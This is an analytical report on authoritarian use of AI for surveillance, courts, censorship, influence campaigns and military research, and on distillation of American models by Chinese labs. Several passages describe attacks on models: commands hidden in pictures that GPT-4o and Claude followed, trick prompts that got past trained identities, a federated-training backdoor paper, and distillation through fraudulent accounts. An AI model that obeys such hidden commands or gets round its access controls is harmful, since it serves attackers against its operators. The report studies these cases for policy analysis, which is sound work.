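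Language models could make the most difference in Uyghur and Tibetan. DeepSeek and most other commercial models handle these languages badly, because a market of 12 million Uyghurs and 6 million Tibetans is too small to interest developers. The state is instead funding a national laboratory, founded in 2023 at Minzu University of China in Beijing, that develops models in Mongolian, Tibetan, Uyghur and Korean. The laboratory wants to build a "public-opinion prevention and control platform" that would collect posts, judge their sentiment, track topics and issue warnings, both in China and in countries along its Belt and Road trade routes.

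The laboratory's website describes only what it aims to build. Companies still advertise for reviewers who read Tibetan and Uyghur, which suggests the software cannot yet replace them. But at least one Tibetan model seems to exist, because China Mobile's Tibet branch sought a contractor in September 2025 to move one to Huawei processors. If such models become good enough, police could search what people like Ms T say on the phone, as well as whom they call, without needing an officer who speaks the language to listen to every conversation.

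### Case files, courts and prisons

Police also use AI to turn information into a case. In 2019 Shanghai launched its "206 System", built by the speech-recognition company iFlytek. The system combines records from police, prosecutors and courts, checks the evidence for gaps and assesses how dangerous a suspect is. Two academics with inside access found that it used more than 50 variables, including a suspect's occupation, assets and credit history, in decisions about arrest and bail. Defence lawyers see its recommendation but not the data or algorithm behind it.

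All this came before LLMs. In 2023 Shanghai's prosecutors began training language models on more than 200,000 legal documents, and in March 2025 they added DeepSeek. The software reviews evidence and recommends sentences. Prosecutors have to explain why and fill in an approval form if they want to be more lenient than the software recommends, either by dropping a case it would prosecute or by choosing probation over prison.

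The software can speed up cases. A system in Anhui province, also from iFlytek, reportedly cuts the time prosecutors spend reviewing common cases, such as theft and traffic accidents, by 50% to 70%. The software can hardly raise the number of convictions, since Chinese courts acquitted only 418 people in 2024. Prisons are trying similar tools. Fujian's prison administration said in March 2025 that it was using DeepSeek to build a "knowledge graph" of inmates from their communications, family background and risk reports.

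Ryan and colleagues do not test the claims about policing, courts and prisons in detail. They warn that officials and suppliers have a motive to exaggerate, so some of these capabilities may be little more than marketing.

### What police do with DeepSeek

DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and within weeks many local Chinese police bureaus announced that they were using it. The Chengdu bureau connected it to the police data centres. In Weiyuan, a county in Gansu province, the police said their system could analyse suspects' movements and vehicle features. A police station in Nanchang used DeepSeek to look up the law in a family's housing dispute. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek*, which collects several of these cases, suggests that some of the experiments were more symbolic than substantive. Beijing had told local governments to adopt AI, and connecting a popular Chinese model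 was a quick way to show that they were complying.

In September 2024, the Cyberspace Administration of China advised users in public safety not to rely on AI alone for decisions. One of the risks it listed was that models make things up. A false statement in a suspect's file could lead to an arrest.

By October 2025 police were also testing DeepSeek to combine case data, write incident reports and advise officers on the spot. The Jamestown Foundation's later study found mostly pilot projects and describes local bureaus as extraordinarily dependent on manpower. It cites Pei's book *The Sentinel State*, which attributes the strength of Chinese surveillance largely to organised people: police officers, local officials and informants. This helps explain why software alone may change less than one might expect. If most information about a suspect comes from neighbours and home visits, someone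 has to enter it before a model can use it.

Much of the demand for AI in local governments' own plans is for office work. Xiamen City Data Administration's *List of Artificial Intelligence Application Scenario Opportunities* (2025) invites companies to bid on 110 possible uses of AI in Xiamen, a large city in south-east China. Most are tasks such as checking forms, marking homework or answering questions from the public. Xiamen's police bureau and its branches asked for eight of the uses, including help with emergency calls, translation for foreigners and a chatbot on residence permits. Only one of the eight, a system to monitor the coast, is clearly for surveillance.

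The most intrusive request came from an urban management office in Huli district. The office wanted to combine police, transport and community data to predict the movements of "persons of concern" and generate plans for watching them. The aim was to give officials earlier warning of "mass incidents", the official term for protests and riots. The office had more than 10,000 roadside video feeds but too little computing power to analyse them properly. The city's petition bureau, which handles complaints against officials, asked for software to identify petitioners' emotional state from their letters.

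Chinese institutions have also filed patents for predicting unrest, many of which the China Media Project has collected. A university in Chongqing designed a system to assess petitioners, using cameras and sound sensors in the rooms where they meet officials. It would rate people as high risk if they posted inflammatory comments more than three times in a month, had no steady job for over a year or stayed at home for seven days or more. The Xinjiang platform used the same kind of rule. An LLM could decide which comments are inflammatory, but it would not make staying at home for a week a more reliable sign of danger.

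It is unclear whether police will fully deploy these systems. Using language models for paperwork could matter sooner. If a model saves an officer an hour of report writing a day, a police force that relies on manpower can use that hour for home visits or for following up camera alerts.

### Russia and Iran

Moscow's police use face recognition against protesters with far less data than Chinese police have. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a detained activist. Police found pictures of the protest online and arrested him in the metro a week later. By his account, officers told him that face-recognition cameras had identified him. In July 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Glukhin v. Russia* that the authorities had violated his rights to privacy and free expression. Reuters reviewed more than 2,000 Russian court cases that year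 and found that face-recognition cameras played an important part in the arrests of hundreds of protesters. Since September 2025 Russia has required sellers to install Max, a state-backed messaging app, on new phones. A language model could help the security services sort messages from such an app, but the documented arrests depended on recognising faces.

Iran enforces its dress code for women with simpler tools. In March 2025 a United Nations fact-finding mission described an app called Nazer that police and approved members of the public use to report women who travel without a headscarf. The user enters the vehicle's number plate, the place and the time, and the owner gets a text message warning that police may impound the vehicle. A frontier model would add little, because a person spots the violation and the software only looks up the number plate. The mission also reported drones over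 Tehran and face recognition at the gate of the city's Amirkabir University. The state has relied on blunter methods against mass protests. In 2022, after Mahsa Amini died in police custody, it arrested thousands of people and repeatedly restricted mobile internet access. In January 2026 it cut off nearly the whole country's internet while security forces shot at protesters. A shutdown makes it harder for people to organise, but it also stops the online messages that police would want a language model to read.

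## Does surveillance AI measurably weaken dissent?

Police tend to buy surveillance technology where they expect unrest. A city with a lot of face recognition may therefore have more protests than a city with little, even if the technology reduces protest. To measure its effect, researchers need a cause of unrest that is unrelated to police purchases.

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) used weather data and concluded that face recognition helps Chinese police suppress unrest, and that police contracts help the companies selling it develop more software.

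### Unrest, contracts and thunder

The economists took their record of unrest from GDELT, a database of events that software extracts from news reports around the world. The record contains 9,267 events in China between 2014 and 2020. Only about a quarter were protests. The rest were demands, such as calls for policy change, and threats, such as threats to boycott.

They then searched 2,997,105 government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for those won by 7,837 Chinese companies that make face-recognition software. Police and other security bodies signed 28,023 of the contracts these companies won. In one, from August 2018, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

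To see whether unrest led to purchases, the economists compared each prefecture (a region usually centred on a city) with itself over time, after removing changes that affected the whole country. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, or about 18 events, police purchases rose by 0.2 standard deviations, or roughly 0.7 contracts, in the next quarter. The average prefecture signed 1.7 contracts a quarter. Purchases were only slightly higher just before unrest, so police seem to have been reacting to it.

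Something else, such as a local economic slump, could still have caused both the unrest and the purchases. The economists therefore used a statistical program to find which combinations of 18 weather measurements, including rain, wind and thunder, best predicted unrest. Few people protest on an ordinary day whatever the weather, so the program could also use whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. The best predictor combined thunder with unrest elsewhere. When unrest rose for these reasons, purchases rose by 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. The method splits the data at random, though, and the median estimate across 100 splits was 0.24.

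It was harder to find out whether the purchases worked. The economists asked whether weather that usually goes with unrest had a weaker effect where police had already bought more AI. Leaving out the smaller terms, their main result is:

change in unrest = 0.92 × weather − 0.23 × weather × AI stock

When police have an average stock of AI, weather one standard deviation more favourable to unrest than average raises unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. When their stock is one standard deviation above average, the same weather raises unrest by 0.69 standard deviations, about a quarter less. In average weather, the AI makes almost no difference to unrest.

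Cameras alone had no measurable effect. A large stock of both cameras and AI cut the weather's effect on protests by more than half, which makes sense if the software needs good video and officers need the software to find a face in it.

The contracts also helped the sellers. Over the two years after a company won its first police contract from a prefecture with recent unrest, it produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49%, and about five of those were for commercial customers. The contracts bring in money and can also give a company government data, such as street video, to train its software on. These companies were also about three times as likely to start exporting as companies whose first contract came from another part of government. If both halves of the study are right, government spending on AI for repression helps fund the development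 of better surveillance tools.

### Weak points in the estimate

In MIT News' *How an "AI-tocracy" emerges*, Beraja says the result "suggests that the technology is effective in chilling unrest." The size of the effect is very uncertain, with the 95% range for the main version of the calculation running from almost no reduction to about half. In two of the four versions, the result is statistically significant only at the looser 10% level.

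The weather measure also gets much of its predictive power from unrest elsewhere, because weather alone, as Beraja and colleagues acknowledge, does not strongly predict unrest. Police stocks of AI grew steadily over these years. If local unrest became less sensitive to unrest elsewhere for some other reason, such as a general tightening of political control, the method could attribute the change to AI. As a check, the economists repeated the calculation with AI bought by public-sector banks, hospitals and schools, which grew over the same period, and found no significant effect. This makes a simple trend over time an unlikely explanation, but police in some places may have become stricter in other ways while they were buying AI.

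Hiring more officers is one such way, and the economists could check it. Police hiring fell in the year after a purchase, and the new recruits were more likely to work at a desk than on patrol. Controlling for past hiring barely changed the estimate. The economists had no similar check for informants or grid workers.

In average weather, a larger combined stock of cameras and AI goes with more unrest, probably because police buy both where trouble is growing. It goes with less unrest only when the weather is more than about 0.4 standard deviations more favourable to unrest than average. The study therefore doesn't show that cameras and AI together reduce unrest overall.

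Censorship could distort the results if police who bought AI also got better at keeping protests out of the news, because unrest would then seem to fall even if only the reporting had. A steady undercount would matter little, since the method compares changes. The economists reply that Chinese censors generally leave reports of local unrest alone, and that other sources, including the American-funded broadcaster Radio Free Asia, give similar totals. They also found similar results for protests, demands and threats, though censors should care about some of these more than others. All this is reasonable evidence against such a bias, but none of it directly tests how local police treat reporters.

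The contracts are an imperfect measure of AI too. The list of companies includes Hikvision, which sells a lot of ordinary equipment. The main analysis also leaves out contracts signed by provincial governments, which account for almost 40% of the police AI contracts in Xinjiang.

The estimate applies to face recognition bought before 2020, so even if it is exactly right, it can't show whether access to a frontier model would weaken dissent further.

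### Arrests and fear

Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, studied how local governments used surveillance. The Golden Shield Project, a national police programme, began with population databases, internet monitoring and identity checks at hotels, internet cafés and stations. If a blacklisted petitioner booked a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the journey.

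About 40 prefectures had finished this first phase by 2005, and about 280 had not. Counties in the first group then increased their spending on police, prosecutors and courts by 4% to 12% more than the others, depending on the method. The Ministry of Public Security had given the first group awards for excellent work, so their police may already have been unusually ambitious. But spending in the two groups had followed similar trends before 2005, which makes that difference less of a worry.

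In the second phase, 660 counties and districts piloted street-camera networks, in three waves completed between 2008 and 2012. Xu used a US congressional commission's list of political prisoners to compare them with other counties. The counties with cameras each detained about 0.1 more political prisoners a year, nearly doubling the average of 0.13. Across all 660, that is about 63 more prisoners a year. The true figure is probably higher, because the commission can list only the cases it hears about.

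The gap had closed by 2017. Xu suggests that police may already have arrested most dissidents, or that people may have learned to hide. The other counties may also have caught up by installing their own cameras.

More arrests do not necessarily mean less dissent, and they can provoke it. In Xu's theory, a ruler who can't tell committed opponents from people with milder complaints has to use public services to keep everyone content. Once surveillance identifies the committed opponents, arresting them costs less. Consistent with this, welfare and farm spending grew more slowly in the counties with the first-phase systems. If the theory is right, surveillance can make life worse even for people who never protest.

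Surveillance may also deter dissent through fear, without arrests. In a survey experiment with more than 500 students at two Chinese universities (Xu 2020, *The Social Costs of Digital vs. In-Person Surveillance*), digital and in-person surveillance both discouraged civic participation, but digital surveillance did less damage to trust between people and to the government's legitimacy. A government that replaced some informants with cameras might therefore keep the deterrent and cause less resentment. But students answering a survey risk much less than people deciding whether to join a protest.

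### Who buys surveillance AI abroad

Beraja, Kao and colleagues, who also wrote *AI-tocracy*, studied exports in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2025). They collected 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, mainly from company announcements and news reports. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215.

Their conclusion that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to import this technology needs some care. Among the 100 largest economies, the average autocracy or weak democracy made 8.5 deals, and the average mature democracy made 18.2. Mature democracies tend to be richer and buy more technology of every kind. The others bought more surveillance AI than one would expect from their wealth and their purchases of other advanced products. The difference between the two main sellers is easier to see:

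| Average deals per importing country | Autocracies and weak democracies | Mature democracies |
|---|---|---|
| From China | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| From the United States | 0.8 | 2.4 |

American companies might hide sales to unpopular governments, but China still stood out when the economists left the United States out of the comparison.

Unlike mature democracies, autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to buy from China in years of unrest. Their purchases coincided with a decline in the quality of their political institutions. The economists think China may be exporting its "surveillance state". But a government that is already undermining elections has its own reasons to buy cameras, so the deals could be a symptom of the decline rather than a cause. These findings cover who buys and when, but do not show that protests fell afterwards.

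### Can AI mislead autocrats?

People who fear punishment hide what they think, so software trained on their words learns from a distorted record. Eddie Yang, a political scientist at Purdue University, calls this the "authoritarian data problem" in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* and tests it with data on Chinese censorship. According to his summary, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), AI censored less accurately the more censorship and repression there had already been. Its accuracy was even worse in a crisis, when a government most needs censorship to work.

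In a separate essay, Yang argues that more data, more computing power or better algorithms would not solve the problem. In his experiment, though, data from freer countries did help. Chinese language models are already trained on a lot of foreign text, so they may be less affected than the systems he tested. Law (2026), in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, doubts that foreign text helps much, because people inside China use coded language that seldom appears on Western platforms. Law, a Hong Kong activist and former legislator, advises Chinese dissidents abroad to write plainly so that censors can't collect new code words from their posts.

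Bad data can also reinforce itself. If a model marks one district as disloyal, police search it harder, find more offences and add them to the model's data. Democracies have this problem too, but critics there can expose it. *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (Crooked Timber, 2023), by a co-author of a *Foreign Affairs* essay on the subject, makes this case but describes the essay's arguments as "plausibility claims", not findings.

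*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) argues that any system that predicts who is dangerous needs a threshold. A low threshold overwhelms police with false alarms and angers innocent people, while a high one misses real opponents. The paper argues that better models can't remove this tradeoff because active dissidents are so rare. Officials also adjust the numbers to please their superiors. As evidence, the paper cites the protests of 2022 in China and of January 2026 in Iran, where millions marched in all 31 provinces despite the cameras. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* also notes that the Chinese protests grew over months under heavy surveillance.

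These protests show that surveillance can't stop every mass movement, but not how many smaller protests it prevented. The estimate in *AI-tocracy* is compatible with large protests, since cutting the effect of a shock by a quarter leaves three-quarters of it.

Much surveillance does not depend on honest speech, and this is the best reply to the data problem. A blacklisted petitioner reveals a travel plan by buying a train ticket, and metro cameras can reveal a person's location from their face. People can adapt by wearing masks or leaving their phones at home, but this makes it harder for them to organise. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is good at identifying people whom the state already suspects. One of their examples of failure also supports the reply. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' Covid health codes red to keep them from travelling to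 a protest. This caused a scandal, but the officials did not need to predict anything, because they already knew whom they wanted to stop.

People's behaviour reveals much less about what the wider public thinks than about who is actively opposing the government. Cameras can identify the people who attend a protest, but not the possibly much larger number who would join if it looked safe. AI can therefore help a government catch known opponents while its leaders still misjudge how unpopular they are.

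### What a study of language models would have to measure

LLMs could change this balance because they can be used to monitor private messages as well as behaviour. Ryan and colleagues tested which political pictures Chinese chatbots would describe, but that test does not measure whether people protest less.

To measure the effect on dissent, researchers would need to know when police began using a model in their ordinary work. Contracts were a fair guide to when police adopted face recognition, but a police bureau can download DeepSeek and run it on servers it already owns without signing a new contract. Announcements are no more reliable, since some bureaus may have adopted the model mainly to impress Beijing. Records of how often officers use it would be much more informative, but foreign researchers are unlikely to get them.

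The study would also have to compare police who use an LLM with police who have the same cameras, face recognition and keyword filters but no LLM. Otherwise it would attribute the older tools' effects to the LLM. Measuring what a frontier model adds would require comparing police who use one with police who use a weaker model for the same job.

A staggered introduction, like the three waves in which counties got cameras, would make the effect easier to measure. Differences in when police get models for each language might also help. If they get a good Uyghur or Tibetan model several years after a Chinese one, researchers could check whether detentions over private messages in that language then rise relative to detentions over messages in Chinese. They would still have to rule out a wider crackdown in the same region at the same time.

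Minxin Pei, in an interview with Cheung (2024), describes China's approach as "preventive repression", which means acting before anything happens. When it works, there is no event for a news database to record, so counting protests would not be enough to measure its effect. A study would also need to count home visits, detentions and people wrongly questioned, and to measure how long police take to act on a message. It should include staff hours too, because the main benefit may be cheaper policing. Law writes that it is still unclear whether AI has significantly reduced the cost of keeping order in China, a cost that one Taiwanese institute put at 1.33 trillion yuan (about $199 billion) for 2019, more than the official military budget.

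Researchers need to measure the effect of people's beliefs about surveillance AI separately from the effect of the technology itself. If people stop criticising the government because they have heard that AI reads everything, a weak model deters them as much as a strong one. In a survey experiment, researchers could describe a basic system to some people and an advanced one to others, then compare how willing each group is to criticise the government.

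The effect may also be too small to detect with the methods used so far. If an LLM reduced the response to a shock by a further 10 percentage points, a study like *AI-tocracy* would need about twelve times as much data to have an 80% chance of detecting the change, because the paper's margin of error is so wide. Using county-level instead of prefecture-level records over the same number of years would probably not provide enough data, since China has only about eight times as many counties as prefectures.

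## What do authoritarian states gain from American models, and do bans on access stop them?

Chinese police and soldiers can run Chinese language models on their own machines, but some have used American ones. Officials have opened ChatGPT accounts, military institutes have adapted Meta's Llama, and researchers have trained Chinese models on answers from GPT and Claude. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China, so people there have to get around a ban to use ChatGPT or Claude. Anyone can download Llama because Meta published its weights.

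### ChatGPT accounts linked to the Chinese state

In October 2025 OpenAI announced that it had banned some users who appeared to have links to Chinese government bodies. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes their requests. One user asked for project plans and promotional material for a social media "probe", supposedly for a government client, that would scan X, Facebook, Instagram, Reddit, TikTok and YouTube for extremist speech and for ethnic, religious and political content. Another wanted help with a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model", which would compare transport bookings with police records and warn officials when certain people travelled.

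Both users went to ChatGPT for the documents that an official or a contractor needs to get a project approved, and neither had it do any monitoring. OpenAI could not tell whether anyone built either tool. The tool in the Uyghur proposal may not need a language model. Long before ChatGPT existed, the Golden Shield Project was alerting local police when a blacklisted petitioner booked a train ticket to Beijing.

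Other users tried to investigate particular people. One asked who was funding an X account that criticised the Chinese government, and another asked who had organised a petition in Mongolia. ChatGPT gave them only public information, which did not include the answers. A third user asked for a daily summary of news that mattered to China, as one might use a search engine. OpenAI thinks these users were individuals acting on their own, not institutions adopting its product.

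OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a user associated with Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT in mid-October 2025 to plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. Takaichi, who became prime minister later that month, had criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia. The plan included hostile comments, complaints to Japanese politicians from fake foreign residents, and posts stirring up anger about living costs and American tariffs. ChatGPT refused to help. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to polish a status report on a campaign with much the same outline, which had evidently gone ahead anyway.

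The refusal probably made little difference, because hardly anyone saw the campaign's posts and a better plan from ChatGPT would not have changed that. OpenAI found the campaign's hashtag and memes online, but no YouTube video had more than four views, and the most popular meme on the art site Pixiv had 108. The user reported that the platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days.

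The user also had ChatGPT edit regular reports on what they called "cyber special operations" against critics of the Communist Party. According to one report, the user's province alone had 300 operators, and others mentioned similar teams elsewhere. One unit had made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of those posts, or under 0.3%, drew more than 300 shares or comments.

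Harassing individuals may have worked better. The reports describe a fake obituary for the dissident Jie Lijian, and operators who posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident that their public statements had broken the law. They also describe thousands of complaints against the X account of another critic, Hui Bo. OpenAI found that account restricted when it checked in November 2025. According to the user, some dissidents posted less or gave up. OpenAI matched several of these claims to real posts, but people who write status reports for their superiors tend to make their work sound successful.

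Most of the AI in these operations seems to have been Chinese or at least local, though the operators used ChatGPT for paperwork. The reports mention AI for monitoring, profiling, translation and writing, and one says that teams in the province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2.5 and the image detector YOLOv8.

That split could partly reflect how OpenAI collects its evidence, since it sees only what people type into its own product. An officer who does all the sensitive work on a police server never appears in its reports, so the cases overrepresent careless users and office tasks. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to say that its models gave repressive governments little help. Still, a user careless enough to describe the harassment of dissidents to an American company would presumably have asked it for more help if local models had been much worse.

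The same pattern appeared in hacking. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) covers Chinese-language accounts that overlapped with known groups targeting Taiwan's semiconductor industry, American universities and think tanks, and ethnic and political groups critical of the Party. The users wrote phishing emails in Chinese, English and Japanese, debugged their tools, and looked into automating more of the work with DeepSeek. OpenAI found that its models saved them some time but gave them no new offensive capability. This finding is already dated because the American models of 2026 are far better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Access to one could help a hacker much more than ChatGPT did in 2025.

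Russian users' experience suggests that the writing itself matters little to how many people see a post. The pro-Kremlin network Rybar, whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers, used ChatGPT to translate posts and to produce short comments in batches. Some AI-written posts in OpenAI's cases reached tens of thousands of views, while others from the same batch got almost none. OpenAI attributes the difference mainly to how popular the posting accounts already were.

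### What Llama gave the PLA, and what replaced it

Open weights suited military researchers better, because they could adapt the model and keep their questions private. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024), an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation, reviews papers by researchers at the PLA, arms companies and police bodies. The best-known paper describes ChatBIT, which researchers at the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences built on Llama-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model that Meta introduced in February 2023. They wanted it to gather intelligence from open sources and answer military questions.

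Adapting a model costs far less than training one. A common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small correction to them. A typical block of parameters in Llama-13B is a grid of 5,120 by 5,120 numbers, or about 26 million. LoRA can represent the correction as the product of two thin grids, one of 5,120 by 8 and one of 8 by 5,120. These hold about 82,000 numbers in total, 0.3% as many as the original grid, so a laboratory with a few graphics cards can train them.

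ChatBIT beat Vicuna-13B, a chat model from American researchers, on BLEU and ROUGE, two standard measures that count how many words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer. A model trained on military dialogue will use more of the vocabulary in a military reference answer, even if its answers are no more accurate. In one example, ChatBIT correctly answered a question about the US Army Research Laboratory that Vicuna got wrong, which is somewhat better evidence than the scores. But because both models are built on Llama-13B, the comparison shows what military training data adds to Llama, not what Llama adds over a Chinese model.

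Two arms companies used Llama 2, the next version. Researchers at the aircraft maker AVIC had it choose settings for jamming enemy radar in simulated air combat, while smaller programs adjusted tactics from moment to moment. Their score in the simulation rose by about 25% to 31%. Researchers at Norinco studied using it to control simulated troops in training exercises. Both projects are prototypes at best, and so is ChatBIT, as far as anyone has shown.

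Meta's licence prohibited military use. Cheung calls such terms "paper tigers", and this seems right, since Meta has no practical way to sue the Academy of Military Sciences or take the weights back.

Alibaba published its first open-weight Qwen models in August 2023, about six months after Meta released Llama. Llama therefore gave a PLA laboratory starting in 2023 perhaps half a year's head start, plus whatever quality difference remained between the models. The researchers also complained that Llama was trained on too little Chinese text and too little material about military affairs.

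Chinese models now fill this role. Luong (2026) reports in *Two Loops* that Qwen had become the largest family of models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them, with more than 100,000 derivatives by March 2026. The PLA asks for DeepSeek and Qwen by name in its notices, and Norinco put DeepSeek rather than Llama in its P60 vehicle. According to the Washington think tank CNAS (2026), a PLA unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan has worked with a Chinese company on a DeepSeek-based system.

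Wildeford's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* cites a CSIS finding that Russian military developers are also adapting Qwen, DeepSeek and other Chinese models to process intelligence and analyse reconnaissance in Ukraine. They run the models on computers with no outside connection. If every American company stopped publishing weights, neither the PLA nor the Russian army would have to replace much.

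### Military researchers who trained models on American answers

Distillation gives a developer part of a closed model's ability, which downloading Llama does not. The most valuable part is reasoning. If the developer collects the closed model's reasoning steps as well as its final answers, the student model can learn a method that works on new questions, rather than only what to say about the original ones.

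Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation had analysed over 60 of the papers in Reuters' review of Chinese military research, and Reuters checked the literature and added about two dozen cases. Cheung told the agency, in the report carried by AsiaOne, that Chinese military scientists were systematically capturing the reasoning of Western models. Cheung (2026), in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, gives more detail. In three of the cases, researchers with military or police links trained a model on a named American one:

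| Researchers | American model | Released | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xidian University and a counterterrorism laboratory of the People's Armed Police | InstructGPT | January 2022 | Better reasoning in a smaller model |
| PLA Unit 96941 | GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | Summaries of software code |
| North University of China, which has close ties to the arms industry | Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | A text classifier for monitoring social media |

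The Xidian team generated eight answers to each question and corrected the weaker ones by hand. The North University team had Claude write artificial examples and trained its classifier on them. Unit 96941 found no significant difference between its small model's summaries and GPT-3.5's in accuracy, completeness or concision. Reuters calls the unit an intelligence and cyber-warfare unit, but Cheung thinks it may belong to the Rocket Force, whose unit numbers all begin with 96.

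The code the unit sent to OpenAI for summarising was presumably not classified, since the unit would not trust an outside model with classified material. A student model trained on ordinary code may do worse on the military code it was meant for.

Many of the other papers, as far as their descriptions show, used distillation only to compress models, not to copy American ones. A smart-city institute of China Electronics Technology Group shrank large security models to fit the processors inside street cameras, where they can pick out faces in poor light. The PLA's work on target recognition for drones and ships also appears to use distillation for compression. Cheung says most public-security research seems to distil Chinese models. He adds that these models may owe some of their ability to Western ones, which is plausible but makes the American contribution much harder to measure.

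A few papers also fit the review's theme less well than their inclusion suggests. Cheung cites one from the University of Science and Technology of China as an attempt to hide where a model came from. According to its title and Cheung's own note, it concerns planting a backdoor in a model that several parties train together. That is an attack on shared training, so it should not be counted as copying from OpenAI. Cheung does not say how many of the papers used an American model as the teacher.

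The American models in the table were old or small. Claude 3 Haiku was the cheapest of its family, and by the time the GPT-3.5 paper came out in 2025, DeepSeek had released a much stronger model for free. A PLA unit that wanted to repeat any of these projects today could use a Chinese model as the teacher and would probably get a better student model. For summarising code or sorting social media posts, an American model now adds almost no capability.

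Cheung answers that Chinese journals take one to two years to publish, so these papers describe experiments on models from 2023 and 2024 and show only the minimum that Chinese researchers can do. He is right about the delay, but it means we cannot learn from the papers whether the same researchers have since switched to the latest Claude or to DeepSeek. Papers about work done in 2026 should start to appear in 2027 and 2028.

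Anyone researching how to fool an American model needs access to that model, and a Chinese one is no substitute. A team at Nanjing University of Science and Technology hid written commands inside pictures of tanks and warships, and reported that GPT-4o and two versions of Claude followed them. The US military has used Claude in its targeting software. Such tests take few queries, so the company that runs the model is unlikely to notice them. A trick that works on the commercial version may not work against the military's own system, because an enemy would first have to get the picture into that system.

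### The dispute over large-scale distillation

The laboratories that build DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi can do much more with answers from American models than a PLA unit can, and the army and the police end up with their models anyway. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June, the company accused Alibaba of another 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 such accounts. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the Washington think tank SCSP, attributes 13 million of the February exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It marks all of these figures as Anthropic's allegations, which nobody outside the company has verified.

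The US government took up the complaint. In April, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that such campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September, a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named six developers (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, formerly Zhipu) and described distillation as the core of their strategy. It said that Moonshot had used "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

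Moonshot denied that distillation was behind Kimi K3 and credited its own innovations. Beijing accused Washington of AI "hegemonism" and said that American companies do the same. The Chinese embassy had already called the White House's claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. Chinese regulators were less categorical in private, according to an American official quoted in a second Reuters investigation, AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs* (2026). The official said that when the US Commerce Department raised the issue in Chengdu in July, the regulators defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against actual theft, but promised nothing specific.

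Some Chinese developers have published papers about training their models on answers from American ones. Reuters' second investigation covers more than 300 documents. In one, from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them and made 10,750 bilingual examples to train a Qwen model further. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. Skill in those languages could be useful for monitoring or influencing people abroad.

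The models' answers about their own identity are weaker evidence. When a team led by the Chinese Academy of Sciences used trick prompts to get past the models' trained identities, output from Alibaba's Qwen-Max identified it as Claude, and output from DeepSeek-V3 named OpenAI as its creator. A model can pick up such phrases from chatbot conversations posted on the web, so the answers don't prove deliberate copying.

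It is harder to tell how much of China's progress comes from distillation. The September advisory makes the strongest claim, but its account of DeepSeek is inconsistent. It dates the copying for R1 and V3 to between late 2024 and mid-2025, yet its list of source models includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. The original R1, released in January 2025, can't have been distilled from either, but DeepSeek kept updating both R1 and V3, so the list may mix up several versions.

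DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude were too few to replace the main stage of training, which takes most of the chips. If each exchange came to 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words), they would total 300 million tokens. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion, about 50,000 times as many. The exchanges could still have helped a lot in the last stage, where developers teach a model to reason, write code and use tools, and where a few thousand good examples can make a difference. The 28.8 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba could have covered far more skills. Even at ten cents each, they would have cost less than $3 million.

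Distillation also lets a Chinese developer short of chips save them for other work, according to CNAS, because American data centres generate the teacher model's answers. If so, distillation partly makes up for export controls, but it mostly helps a developer reproduce existing capabilities, since a model trained on Claude's answers learns what Claude can already do.

An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. SCSP, which takes the threat seriously, also warns that "convergence does not establish causation". Settling the question would require training the same model with and without answers from American models, and any Chinese company that has done so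 has good reason not to publish the result.

### What company bans stop and what gets through

Anthropic prohibits the use of its services in China because of "legal, regulatory, and security risks", as The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Chinese AI Firms Used 16 Million Claude Queries* (2026) reports. The ban stops open, institutional use. A Chinese ministry cannot sign a contract for Claude, get technical support or build a national police system on accounts that might be closed without warning.

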